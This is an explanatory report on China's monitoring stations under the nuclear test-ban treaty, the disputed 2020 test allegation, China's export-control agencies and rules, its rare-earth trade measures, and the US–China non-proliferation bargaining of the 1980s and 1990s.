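The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) assigns China 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, as part of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. China has built ten of the stations, although it has not ratified the treaty and the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the network, has certified six of the ten. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and both governments cited the network's findings.

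### Hosting, building, sending data and certifying

A country can take part in the network in several ways before it ratifies the treaty:

- *Hosting* means providing the site. The treaty lists the location of every station.
- *Building* ends when the equipment is in place and testing can start. The CTBTO then counts the station as installed.
- *Sending data* means transmitting the station's measurements to a data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and shares the results with member states.
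- *Certifying* is the CTBTO's confirmation that a station meets its technical specifications and performance criteria.

Ratifying is a separate step, by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. The United States has not ratified the CTBT either, but the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists an American station among those whose certification the organization reviewed and confirmed that year.

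Stations can send data before they are certified and can stop sending it after certification. When the CTBTO certified the first Chinese station in December 2016, five others were already sending data, according to its notice *First station certified in China* (2016). In 2018 all of China's certified stations stopped sending data for more than a year.

Certification reveals less about China's conduct than an OPCW inspection does, because the CTBTO certifies only that a station works properly.

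### How the stations detect a test

Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts compare the two types of wave to judge what caused a tremor, but this is less reliable when the signal is weak.

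Infrasound stations detect large explosions in the atmosphere by picking up sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations draw in air and measure the radioactive particles in it. Some also collect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak out of an underground test. Only radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but a well-sealed underground test may release too little radioactive material for them to detect. The network also has underwater listening stations, but none are in China.

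The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* gives the status of each Chinese facility. The certification dates below come from the CTBTO (2017) and, for Kunming, from the 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office.

| Place | Code | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | RN21 | Radionuclide | Certified December 2016 |
| Guangzhou | RN22 | Radionuclide | Certified September 2017 |
| Hailar | PS12 | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
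| Lanzhou | PS13 | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| Beijing | RN20 | Radionuclide | Certified December 2017 |
| Kunming | IS16 | Infrasound | Certified August 2025 |
| Xi'an | AS23 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification process began October 2025 |
| Sheshan (Shanghai) | AS22 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification process began October 2025 |
| Baijiatuan (Beijing) | AS20 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
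| Kunming | AS21 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Beijing | IS15 | Infrasound | Under construction |
| Beijing | RL6 | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

The CTBTO's list matches the white paper, which counts five certified radionuclide and seismic stations plus the infrasound station at Kunming. Primary seismic stations send data continuously, while auxiliary ones send it on request from the data centre. All of China's primary seismic and radionuclide stations are certified, so the main gap in certification is the second infrasound station, in Beijing.

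China is still behind most other host countries in station certification. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the network's 321 stations (91%), but only six of China's 11. Only eight stations worldwide were fully equipped but not certified, and China's four auxiliary stations appear to be among them.

### Why the first certificate took 20 years

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and the CTBTO certified the radionuclide station in Lanzhou 20 years later. For most of that time, the data centre in Vienna received nothing from China. No Chinese station was connected to it until 2013, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*, published around the beginning of 2014.

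One possible reason is that Chinese officials lacked a domestic legal basis for sending the data. The Foreign Ministry's list of non-proliferation laws includes none for the CTBT, so no statute required an institute running a station to send measurements abroad. The treaty does not yet require it either, since the CTBTO (2025) describes providing data to check compliance as a task for after the treaty takes effect. China also has no facility agreement with the CTBTO. These agreements cover maintenance and upgrades, and exempt the organisation from taxes and customs duties.

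But none of this prevented certification. China obtained its six certificates without ratifying the treaty or concluding a facility agreement. Thirty-nine of the network's 89 host countries had not signed such an agreement or arrangement by the end of 2025. The lack of a law may have made officials cautious, but they were evidently able to proceed without one.

Another explanation is that China was waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) notes a common expectation that other holdouts would ratify if the United States did. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports that a Chinese spokesman complained in April 2020 that US policy documents ruled out pushing for ratification. Waiting for the United States may well explain why China has not ratified, but it is a less convincing reason for the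 delay at the stations, because the United States had still not ratified when China went ahead with them.

The speed of the later certifications suggests that the main obstacle had been a political decision in Beijing. China gained four more certificates within a year of the first, which would have been difficult if the stations had needed much technical work. The military probably had a say too. After the 2017 certifications, the head of the CTBTO met China's foreign minister and a general from the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department.

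Progress then slowed again, and almost eight years passed before the Kunming certificate. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's current head, presented it during a visit to China from 20 to 25 October 2025. According to Global Times (2025), Floyd met officials from the foreign and defence ministries and the China Earthquake Administration, and attended a ceremony starting the certification of the Xi'an and Shanghai stations. That year, the CTBTO also made maintenance visits to the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou.

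### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

In 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data" from its monitoring stations. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the data had stopped for more than a year and resumed the previous August.

A CTBTO spokeswoman said that all certified stations in China stopped transmitting in 2018, after testing and certification ended. They resumed in August 2019, once negotiators had agreed contracts with the Chinese operators for work after certification. Kimball accepts the interruption as a normal part of bringing stations into service.

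The timing fits the CTBTO's account, since all five stations stopped sending data after certification and restarted once the contracts were ready. But the account does not explain why the talks took so long, or why China did not keep sending data in the meantime, as it had from several stations before certification.

American suspicion was understandable, because the State Department also thought that China had probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, when the data stopped. But turning off China's seismic stations would have done little to hide a test at Lop Nur, its old test site in the western desert, because stations abroad kept recording. The one at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 800 km away, is closer to the site than either of China's certified seismic stations. Losing the radionuclide station at Lanzhou would have mattered more, because it lies east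 of Lop Nur and the prevailing winds blow from the west.

The State Department acknowledged that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data than a test. The interruption also ended ten months before the alleged test of June 2020. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* quotes the CTBTO spokeswoman as saying that transmission had continued with virtually no interruption since September 2019. She spoke before the alleged test, however, and Floyd did not mention in his 2026 statements what the Chinese stations recorded that day.

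### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

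On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the event as 9:18 GMT and its seismic magnitude as 2.75. In Geneva six days later, Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" and said the data came from a station in Kazakhstan that is part of the monitoring network, according to Newsday.

In a CTBTO statement on 6 February, Floyd said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time (CTBTO, 2026). In a second statement on 17 February, he said it had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that the data alone could not establish their cause. According to the CTBTO (2026), the events were far below the level at which the network can identify nuclear explosions, which is about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

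The two statements are compatible, because the network can record a tremor even when no one can tell what caused it. But the first statement gave the impression that nothing had happened. Osugi found no clear reason why Floyd waited 11 days to mention the two events.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal, which it estimated was equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion, but natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way, as Connecticut Public (2026) reported.

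The location is just as uncertain. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) places the event beneath the Lop Nur test site, but Floyd's coordinates are more than 100 km from the site. Neither location is reliable, because the signal comes from a single station.

### Could China have muffled the explosion?

The US case depends on decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs some of the shock, so the surrounding rock shakes less and the explosion looks smaller at distant seismic stations.

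A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield of a test in salt by a factor of 70. The expected factor in harder rock, like that at Lop Nur, was only 20 to 40. Rombach applies that range to the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes and gets a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. With NORSAR's estimate, the same calculation gives 60 to 600 tonnes.

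Rombach correctly argues that 200 to 400 tonnes would be unusually large for the experiments the treaty permits, which use conventional explosives or nuclear material that does not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. But that figure applies only if the tremor came from an explosion in a cavity, not from an earthquake.

The double signal is a better argument for decoupling. Rombach suggests that the second tremor came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. Both tremors should then have come from the same place, but Floyd's coordinates for them are about 60 km apart. The difference may only reflect how hard such weak signals are to locate, so it does not rule out a collapse, but it does not support the theory either.

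Other evidence is inconclusive. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the event, though a well-sealed test might not release any. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation. Other analysts have seen new tunnels, roads and boreholes at the site, but the American and Russian test sites have had similar construction.

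New test data could help China check computer models and design smaller warheads. It conducted only 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, with fairly basic instruments, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. This gives China a motive to test but doesn't show that it carried out any particular test, and the American charge remains unproven on the evidence that governments and scientists have published.

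The United States has since tried to improve its ability to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off a large underground chemical explosion, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington accuses China of conducting.

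### How China replied

China's first response came from its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, who rejected American "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the alleged test, according to ThePrint. On 11 February the Foreign Ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, and DiNanno mentioned that order just before accusing China.

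Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, says in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is baseless. The statement does not demonstrate this, because the network can identify tests only above about 500 tonnes and so cannot rule out a smaller one. Six days later, Floyd's second statement weakened Li's argument further.

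If the CTBT were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection, whereas an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's own council votes to stop it. Inspectors could search an area no more than 50 km across, too small to include both locations that Floyd gave.

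China could invite foreign experts to Lop Nur before the treaty enters into force. The Biden administration offered the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a visit to the American test site in Nevada as a confidence-building measure, but China and Russia declined.

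## Which ministries decide, and under which law

The type of goods determines which Chinese ministry decides on a sensitive export. The Ministry of Commerce licenses most dual-use items, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves controlled chemicals, the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) reviews nuclear goods, and the defence industry regulator handles arms. Customs checks licences at the border. The State Council and the Central Military Commission make the final decision in the most important cases.

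In December 2024, a single regulation replaced China's separate rules for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical dual-use goods. China has also used the same powers in its trade dispute with the United States.

### The system in 2005

Medeiros described the licensing system in 2005, relying heavily on interviews with Chinese officials, analysts and businesspeople. At the time, the Ministry of Commerce took part in almost every decision except those on arms. One division did most of the work with eight to ten staff, compared with a few hundred at the equivalent American bureau. Many of the division's staff were recent graduates with little experience of export controls.

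The division sorted applications into those to approve, those to reject and those it was unsure about. It sent the uncertain ones to other agencies, such as the Foreign Ministry, or to technical experts, and it could ask a Chinese embassy to look into the buyer. If the agencies disagreed, the case moved up from division heads to department heads, then to ministers and, in theory, to the State Council. Officials said disputes seldom went above department heads.

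Other bodies had narrower roles:

- *The CAEA* reviewed exports of nuclear goods and advised on nuclear dual-use items. It no longer belonged to the state nuclear corporation, but it was part of the defence industry regulator, then called COSTIND.
- *COSTIND* licensed arms exports without the Ministry of Commerce. It had to consult others only on "important" sales, a word the rules did not define.
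- *The military's General Armaments Department* gave an opinion if a sale might weaken one of China's own military capabilities. Some defence companies went to it for their licences instead of to COSTIND, for what officials called historical reasons.
- *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) implementation office* had 20 to 30 staff and belonged to the state planning commission. Its nominal head was a vice-premier, which gave it more authority over provincial governments.
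- *Customs* had about 46,000 officers, but smuggling took up most of their attention. Few could recognise a controlled machine part by looking at it, so the government was giving controlled goods numerical codes that any officer could look up. It had done so for only about 30% of them.

### Who decides now

The table shows the present division of work, except for the arms entry, which describes the system in 2012, when Huang studied it. By then a new agency, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), had replaced COSTIND.

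| Item | Who licenses it | Who else has a say | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear goods, such as reactors and fuel | CAEA reviews first, then the Ministry of Commerce or, for nuclear material, the defence industry regulator; Commerce issues the licence | Foreign Ministry if the sale could seriously affect foreign policy; State Council if necessary | Nuclear export regulations, revised 2006 |
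| Dual-use goods, except controlled chemicals | Ministry of Commerce | Other departments, if Commerce involves them; State Council, sometimes with the Central Military Commission, for major cases | Dual-use regulation, 2024 |
| Category 1 chemicals | State Council, after an opinion from MIIT; Commerce issues the licence | – | Decree 190 |
| Category 2 and 3 chemicals | MIIT; Commerce issues the licence | – | Decree 190 |
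| Arms, including complete missiles | SASTIND | Foreign Ministry and the military; State Council and Central Military Commission settle disputes | Arms export regulations, revised 2002 |

A National Mechanism for Coordinating Export Controls sits above the ministries, guides work on dual-use goods and coordinates major matters. The 2024 regulation does not name the mechanism's members. The Ministry of Commerce runs the system day to day and can delegate tasks to provincial commerce departments. The ministry needs approval from the State Council, in some cases jointly with the Central Military Commission, for major policies, temporary controls on unlisted goods, and bans on exports to a particular country or buyer.

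Customs must refuse to release dual-use goods that lack a required licence. If an exporter presents no licence but officers have evidence that the goods may be controlled, the officers can demand the contract and technical details, and ask the Ministry of Commerce to identify the goods. The shipment stays in port until they have an answer. The ministry's help makes up for some of the officers' lack of technical knowledge, but an officer still has to become suspicious first.

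### The chemical weapons office and the joint meeting

China needs a larger organisation for chemicals because the CWC also requires it to declare its plants and receive inspectors. The implementation office has moved to MIIT, where it handles daily coordination. Above it, an inter-ministerial joint meeting brings together 17 government bodies, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The meeting settles important questions about carrying out the convention, suggests changes to the rules and coordinates the reception of inspectors. MIIT, not the joint meeting, approves exports.

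Provincial governments have their own implementation bodies, and so do cities and counties in regions with large chemical industries. A few dozen people in Beijing could hardly supervise more than a thousand declared sites on their own. The Foreign Ministry has a separate office for the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned, because that work mostly involves dealing with the Japanese government.

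### Promoting exports and restricting them

The Ministry of Commerce is supposed to help Chinese companies sell abroad and to stop some of their sales. Medeiros thought this tension could affect its decisions, especially those made by more senior officials who might not know the details of running weapons-related export controls. He noted that the US Commerce Department has the same two jobs, and he could not tell how much the tension mattered in practice.

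A trade ministry is a reasonable choice for this work because it knows the exporters, and because companies that depend on it for other permissions have a reason to cooperate. It also has less of a conflict of interest than COSTIND had, since it has less at stake in any single company. COSTIND was responsible for the growth of the defence companies whose arms exports it licensed. In the ring magnet case of the 1990s, the nuclear corporation had been approving its own subsidiaries' sales.

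MIIT now has a similar conflict of interest in the chemical field, because it is responsible for developing the industries it regulates. It also oversees SASTIND. OPCW inspections under the convention are a partial remedy because they can reveal a badly supervised plant, but the inspectors do not review export licences.

The Ministry of Commerce must refer a sale of dual-use goods to higher authorities if it would significantly affect national security and interests. Their review could correct the ministry's decisions if it is too keen on exports. But the ministry first judges whether the effect is significant, and an official who underestimates a risk is unlikely to refer the case. The rules do not provide for an outside body to review a sample of approved licences, and China does not publish enough licensing data for anyone else to do so.

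### The Foreign Ministry's limited weight

The Foreign Ministry has to answer the protests when a Chinese export causes trouble abroad, but it usually only advises on whether to allow such exports. According to Medeiros, it seldom had the most influence in these discussions in the early 1990s. Its role had shrunk further by 2005, as the Ministry of Commerce took the lead on export controls, including investigations.

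It still had some influence. It kept a database of about 300 foreign end users and could use urgent "red letter documents" to tell companies and provinces not to export particular goods, even unlisted ones. Its officials also advised against some lawful sales because the United States might sanction the companies involved.

The State Council's 2024 regulation gives the Foreign Ministry a smaller formal role in licensing than one of the rules it replaced. The old nuclear dual-use regulations required the Ministry of Commerce to decide jointly with the China Atomic Energy Authority, and to involve the Foreign Ministry if a sale affected foreign policy. Now Commerce may review an application "either alone or in conjunction with relevant national departments". The regulation names the Foreign Ministry only for broader tasks, such as international cooperation and assessing the risks of destination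 countries. Commerce may well still consult both bodies on sensitive nuclear sales, but the regulation does not require it to.

Foreign policy concerns can prevail over the military's when a dispute reaches the top leadership. Huang reported more frequent disagreements over controversial arms deals in the years before 2012. In 2008 a Chinese arms shipment to Zimbabwe caused an international outcry, and the leadership cancelled the deal. Huang took this as evidence that the military does not always win. The case is weaker evidence about routine dual-use licences, which rarely attract that kind of attention.

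### From four sets of rules to one

The Export Control Law, passed by the legislature, took effect on 1 December 2020 and gave controls on arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods a common legal basis. It did not immediately replace the State Council's older regulations. For another four years, a company selling laboratory equipment might have had to work out whether the missile, nuclear, biological or chemical rules applied to it.

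The dual-use regulation ended this on 1 December 2024. Article 50 repealed four sets of rules by name:

- the regulations on nuclear dual-use items, from 1998;
- the missile regulations, from 2002;
- the regulations on dual-use biological items, from 2002;
- the measures on certain chemicals and related equipment, from 2002.

The merger was only partial. The regulations on nuclear exports, nuclear materials and arms exports remain in force, as does Decree 190 on controlled chemicals. Complete missiles, which were in Part I of the old missile list, moved to the arms export list.

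Exporters benefit mainly from having a single procedure and a single control list, which the government published in November 2024. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide on a licence application. A company with a good compliance system and regular customers can get a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years, instead of applying for each one. Some exporters, such as those returning repaired goods to the same customer, need only register the shipment and obtain a certificate.

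The catch-all clause is also broader. The old missile and biological clauses covered unlisted goods only if the buyer would use them "directly" for a weapon or weapons programme. Article 12 of the Export Control Law requires a licence for unlisted goods whenever the exporter knows, should know or has been told by officials that they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, be used for terrorism, or endanger China's national security and interests.

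The new regulation drops the specific promises that the old rules required from buyers, such as not using nuclear dual-use goods in fuel work outside IAEA safeguards. It requires only that end users make whatever commitments the ministry asks for, keep to the declared use and not pass the goods on without permission. The ministry can still require the old promises in its forms, and presumably does, but it can now change them without the State Council's approval.

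### Two official lists that disagree

Two recent Chinese government lists of the rules in force do not match. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs list, updated on 29 August 2025, still includes the 2002 biological export regulations alongside the 2024 regulation that repealed them. The annex to the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper omits the 2002 regulations and gives the 2024 regulation as the only one for dual-use items.

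Article 50 shows that the white paper is correct. The Foreign Ministry's list omits the other three repealed rules, so officials probably left the biological entry in by mistake. An exporter who relied on that entry could consult a pathogen list last revised in 2006.

The white paper's annex is also incomplete. It has no biological section and does not mention the Biosecurity Law, which contains China's explicit ban on biological weapons. It does include regulations on safeguards for nuclear trade and cooperation that are missing from the Foreign Ministry's list. Anyone checking which rules are in force has to read the repeal clauses.

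### Rare earths and the trade dispute

The Ministry of Commerce banned dual-use exports to American military users on 3 December 2024, two days after the dual-use regulation took effect and one day after the United States tightened its own controls on chip technology for China. The ministry's notice also said that China would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check graphite exports more strictly.

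China added more controls in 2025, as it fought with the United States over tariffs. In April it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of world refining at more than 90%. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October measures for a year after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

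| Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
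| Five more rare earths, some battery and graphite items, and some foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The ministry can also use its non-proliferation powers for other purposes. Under the 2024 regulation, it can put a foreign buyer on a control list for using Chinese goods in a weapons programme, or because the buyer "may endanger national security and national interests". Article 49 lets the ministry apply the rules to foreign companies that pass on Chinese goods or make products containing them. The ministry could use this power to stop a middleman from reselling centrifuge parts or to restrict magnets for an American car factory.

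The legal basis is the same whether China uses export controls to carry out non-proliferation commitments or for other purposes, so the purpose has to be judged from the goods, the buyer and what leads China to change its decisions. Requiring a licence for a nerve-agent precursor implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whoever the buyer is. No treaty on weapons of mass destruction restricts trade in gallium or rare earths. Very pure graphite can be used in reactors and is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, so licensing its export fits China's commitments to the group. Singling out American buyers for stricter checks does not, because the United States already has nuclear weapons.

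The suspensions are the clearest evidence that China uses the ban as leverage. The Ministry of Commerce said it was continuing to suspend the ban on the 16 American entities to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, as 凤凰网's *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026) reported. China could not have suspended the ban as part of a trade deal if a treaty had required it.

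The December 2024 notice justified the controls by citing national security and interests as well as "non-proliferation and other international obligations". In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Ministry of Commerce, said that the controls protect China's security and help prevent greater international instability. China can also cite American limits on chip sales, and Article 48 of the Export Control Law allows it to respond in kind when another country abuses export controls against it.

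The security argument has some force. Missiles contain rare-earth magnets, and the regulation defines dual-use items to include anything that adds to "military potential", not just goods for weapons of mass destruction. A government may reasonably refuse to supply a rival's armed forces. The security argument explains the ban on sales to the US military, which China has kept in force throughout the truce, much better than it explains the measures China suspended as part of a trade deal. The non-proliferation argument is weak for both the ban and the suspended measures.

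The dispute also fits poorly with China's diplomatic position. In the November 2025 white paper, published while several of these measures were suspended, China said it opposed "the use of export controls as a tool for decoupling" and the abuse of controls under the pretext of non-proliferation. Foreign governments now have more reason to ask which kind of control they face when a Chinese official cites non-proliferation.

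So far, the bargaining does not appear to have weakened any control that a treaty requires. Chinese companies that want to sell dual-use goods to the 16 American entities must still apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which reviews each application under the 2024 regulation.

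## Why China adopted export controls in the 1990s

In the early 1960s Chinese leaders argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. By 1998 China had published rules to stop its companies from contributing to that spread. Researchers explain the change in four main ways: the detail of the treaties China joined, American pressure and rewards, new Chinese views of the country's security and image, and the time it took to build competent offices. These explanations imply different predictions about which rules China would keep if the United States stopped pressing for them.

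### China before the controls

In 1961, three years before China's first nuclear test, Premier Zhou Enlai said that if all countries had nuclear weapons, nuclear war would become less likely. In a 1963 statement, the government welcomed socialist countries having the bomb. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the *People's Daily* called it collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Chinese officials argued that the superpowers' arsenals made other countries want nuclear weapons, so the superpowers had to disarm first.

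China was more cautious in practice, as Medeiros showed in a 2002 dissertation on US–China talks. China reportedly refused requests for nuclear weapons help from Egypt in the 1960s and Libya in 1970. Pakistan was the main exception. American intelligence indicates that China probably gave Pakistan a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Export controls would not have prevented this, since China's most senior leaders presumably made the decision.

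Other sales had more to do with money. Under the planned economy the state subsidised the defence industries, so they had little reason to export. Deng Xiaoping's reforms, which began in the late 1970s, required nuclear and aerospace firms to earn much of their own funding. According to Hu, civilian goods made up only 42% of the nuclear industry's output in 1989, compared with 86% in military electronics. The nuclear industry therefore looked for customers abroad, and was sometimes careless about whom it sold to. In 1982 a broker sold Chinese heavy water without safeguards to India, China's main regional rival, for India's nuclear weapons programme.

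The reforms also made it harder for officials to control exports through unpublished orders. When 10 to 15 national corporations handled all of China's foreign trade, a ministry could tell them what not to sell. By the early 1990s more than 2,500 companies had trading rights, and Chinese practice was to allow any export not listed as banned. The government needed published rules to restrain so many companies, but that need does not explain why China's leaders came to want restraint.

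### Four explanations

The treaty-detail argument comes from the 2005 RAND study, in which Medeiros found that China adopted explicit controls more readily when a treaty specifically required them. The argument assumes that China wants to avoid an obvious breach of treaties it has joined, and that detail makes a breach easier to see. Anyone can compare a Chinese list of chemicals with the CWC's schedules, whereas under a vague treaty a government can say that its internal orders are enough. Detailed Chinese rules that no treaty required would count against the argument, as would long inaction under a treaty that did require them. The argument also cannot explain why China acted in one year and not another when the treaty's text had stayed the same.

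Medeiros gave more weight to American pressure and reward in the dissertation, which drew on more than 70 interviews with Chinese and American officials and experts. This explanation has three premises:

- The United States asked for particular steps.
- It controlled things China wanted, such as reactor technology, satellite launch contracts and successful summits.
- China took the steps because of that link.

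The third premise is the hardest to prove. Medeiros acknowledged that much of the evidence is classified and that several causes may have produced the same decision. He therefore distinguished "major" American influence, without which a change probably would not have happened, from "supportive" influence, which sped up a change already under way. Evidence that China adopted controls without any American request, or long resisted heavy pressure, would count against this explanation.

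A third group of explanations concerns what Chinese officials believed. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Social States* (2008) that taking part in international institutions can change how a government behaves, even without threats or payments. He described three ways this "socialisation" can happen: officials copy the habits of other delegations, they seek praise and avoid criticism, or colleagues persuade them that an agreement is good for their country. Only persuasion changes their view of what China needs, since an official who fears criticism may vote for a treaty while still believing it is a trick.

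China's decision to stop nuclear testing is good evidence that it cared about its image. By early 1996, when France finished its last series of tests, China was the only country still testing. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe protests from three Central Asian neighbours and opposition to testing across the developing world. When China announced its moratorium that July, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. The pressure was also financial, because Japan had frozen its grants to China, though not the soft loans that made up most of its aid.

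However, the test ban concerned China's own weapons, and a government can care about its reputation on testing while letting its companies sell what they like. Extending the socialisation argument to export controls requires evidence that officials came to value those too. The argument would be much weaker if China restricted exports only in return for concrete rewards, or if officials kept describing the restrictions as favours to Washington.

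The last explanation is that China's leaders accepted the need for controls before the government could run them. The Foreign Ministry had no disarmament division before 1982, and in the mid-1980s no Chinese official specialised in nuclear non-proliferation. The nuclear ministry dealt with the IAEA through its own mission in Vienna, so diplomats did not see its contracts. The Foreign Ministry did not set up a full arms control department until 1997.

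The nuclear dual-use list suggests that China could issue rules fairly quickly once its leaders wanted them, and so that a lack of capacity was not the main obstacle. Wolf recalled that Chinese negotiators called it impossible to issue dual-use controls before the October 1997 summit, because getting agencies to agree would be even harder than drafting a list. Yet China had already issued an interim list that June, and the full regulations followed a year later. Administrative weakness probably explains delays of a year or two better than delays of five or ten.

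### The bargain over nuclear cooperation

The best evidence for American influence is a nuclear cooperation agreement that took 16 years to complete. In the early 1980s China was short of energy and planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. It particularly wanted American reactor technology, but US law required such an agreement before American companies could sell it. Talks began in 1981 and stalled the next year over China's nuclear exports.

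China joined the IAEA in January 1984. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a White House toast that China did not "advocate or encourage" proliferation. China and the United States initialled an agreement in April, but reports then emerged that Chinese scientists had visited Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In 1985 the US envoy Richard Kennedy took to Beijing a written summary of what the United States thought China had promised. Chinese officials refused to sign it, though Kennedy said they had accepted its contents orally.

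The United States and China signed the nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985. Congress approved it in December, but with conditions. Before exports could begin, the president had to certify that China met certain non-proliferation requirements and, under *Public Law 99-183* (1985), send Congress a report on China's policies and practices. President Reagan was unwilling to certify this. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded a further certification. China had received no reactors under the agreement, despite the promises it had made.

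In 1994 American officials suggested reviving the agreement, and serious negotiations began the following spring. The chief American account is State Department official Robert Einhorn's February 1998 testimony to Congress, *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*. He listed four goals, which went beyond US law in some respects.

| What the United States wanted | What China gave |
|---|---|
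| An end to help for Pakistan's unsafeguarded facilities and weapons programme | The May 1996 pledge not to help unsafeguarded facilities anywhere, which China later confirmed also covered technology and information |
| Less nuclear cooperation with Iran, even under safeguards | Suspension of a sale of two power reactors; cancellation of a uranium conversion plant; an assurance of no new cooperation |
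| Working controls on nuclear and dual-use exports | A circular in May 1997, regulations in September, and a promise of dual-use regulations by mid-1998 |
| Membership of a supplier group | Entry into the Zangger Committee in October 1997 |

The United States applied pressure as well as offering rewards. In early 1996, it held up all Export-Import Bank loans to China for three months over the ring magnets. China issued its nuclear export regulations seven weeks before the October 1997 summit and joined the Zangger Committee 13 days before it. The talks ended on the day of the summit, 29 October, when President Clinton received President Jiang Zemin at the White House. Medeiros thought that by this stage the prospect of better relations with Washington mattered most to China.

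Giving up reactor sales to Iran was probably China's biggest concession, since the NPT allowed them under safeguards. China had already shown that its restraint could depend on American behaviour. In 1992, according to Hu, it cancelled a research reactor for Iran after the United States intervened, then announced a much larger power reactor in response to the American sale of fighters to Taiwan. The 1997 assurance still allowed China to finish its few existing projects in Iran, which Einhorn considered harmless.

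After long talks, the United States made China eligible for American nuclear exports, but every sale still needed a licence, which Washington could refuse or revoke. President Clinton told Congress in January 1998 that he had made the certifications, in a letter published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1998). Congress's review period ended on 18 March, and the agreement could then be implemented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *US-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2005). The two governments had also agreed at the summit to work together on reactor safety, export controls and the protection of nuclear materials.

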